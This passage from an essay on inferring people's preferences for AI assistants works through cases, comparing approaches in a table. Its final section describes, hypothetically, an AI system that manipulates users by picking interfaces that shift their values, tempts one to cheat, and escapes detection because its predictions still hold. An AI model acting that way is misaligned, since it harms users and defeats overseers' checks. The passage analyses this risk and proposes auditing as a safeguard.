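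People also have to agree on the norms. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people judge most divisions of money more harshly when a language model makes them on someone's behalf. Tan and colleagues could reply that norms are supposed to depend on the role. But people may judge a language model harshly only because the idea is new to them, and a norm based on that reaction could soon look outdated. The people a lie would hurt may also have no say when a company writes the rules for its own assistant.

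### Where the answers agree

| Answer | Dora's rolls | Max's money | An offer of 3 dollars to Tessa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One underlying preference | Report honestly, if the dial is the distortion | Share with people, and correct false beliefs about who gets the money | Refuse to teach an AI; after training, decide whether her old or new standard is the distorted one |
| Choices that hold everywhere | No guidance | Share with people, and keep money that nobody would get | Refuse while an AI is learning; after training, no guidance |
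| Constructed values | Show her the consequences and help her decide | Help him decide what, if anything, he owes a machine | Ask her again, and treat the answer as provisional |
| Norms for the role | Report honestly | Tell him who benefits, then follow his wishes | Tell her if an AI is learning, then follow her wishes |

None of the answers requires treating Max's refusal to pay a machine as evidence that he is unfair to people. His choices look inconsistent only if the record omits who gets the money. The same is true of Tessa's choices while she is training an AI, if she wants to teach it. A developer should therefore describe the options fully before asking which of a person's choices to trust, because doing so will remove some of the conflicts.

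The answers differ about Dora, and about Tessa after the training, because each person makes different choices from the same options. It seems reasonable to use a norm to settle Dora's case, since her lie would take money from somebody who hasn't agreed to the risk. Tessa's refusal costs the proposer 7 dollars, but the rules of the game give her the right to refuse, so her assistant should probably just ask her.

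### When the AI changes the values it learns

Asking a person which choices reflect her values is less neutral if the AI can influence her answer. Programmers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the AI can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores the results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduced Dynamic Reward Markov decision processes, which replace the single reward function with a family of reward functions, R_θ. Here θ stands for what the person currently values, which may change under the AI's influence. The same event can then score well by one of her reward functions and badly by another.

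The paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically give an AI a reason to influence people in questionable ways. Dora's case illustrates how this could happen. The choice model implied that reporting only sixes leaves her 17 cents better off, judged by the values she has when using the dial, but 29 cents worse off, judged by the values she has when reporting for herself.

Suppose a system chooses which interface to show her and scores itself by what she values while using that interface. Its score is 17 cents higher if she cheats with the dial than if she reports the rolls honestly herself, so it shows her the dial, even though she ends up worse off by her other values.

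The system may then learn from the results. After it has shown many people the dial, its records contain mostly cheating, so its next version estimates that people care little about honesty and becomes even more likely to offer the dial. This can happen without anyone intending it, and checking the system's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who use the dial do behave as predicted.

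P* provides some protection, because it counts only choices that hold under every condition. If Dora never cheated under any existing interface, a new one couldn't make cheating rank above honesty. But if she cheated under that new interface, even if under no other, P* would no longer rank the two. A system could therefore gain more freedom by inventing an interface that tempts her to cheat. Bernheim and Rangel would let a planner disregard situations that confuse or manipulate people, but the planner would have to be someone other than the system that designed those situations.

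If people construct their values while answering, every way of asking influences them to some extent, and the assistant can't avoid this by staying neutral. Slovic describes a similar worry about doctors, drawn from the philosopher Douglas MacLean. A doctor who explains the options helps to form the patient's preference, so she should do it consciously and without dominating him. An assistant could follow a comparable norm, such as a rule against choosing an interface because its users are easier to satisfy. Auditors could check this by comparing the interfaces the system tried with the ones it kept, even if they didn't know which of Dora's choices reflected her real values.
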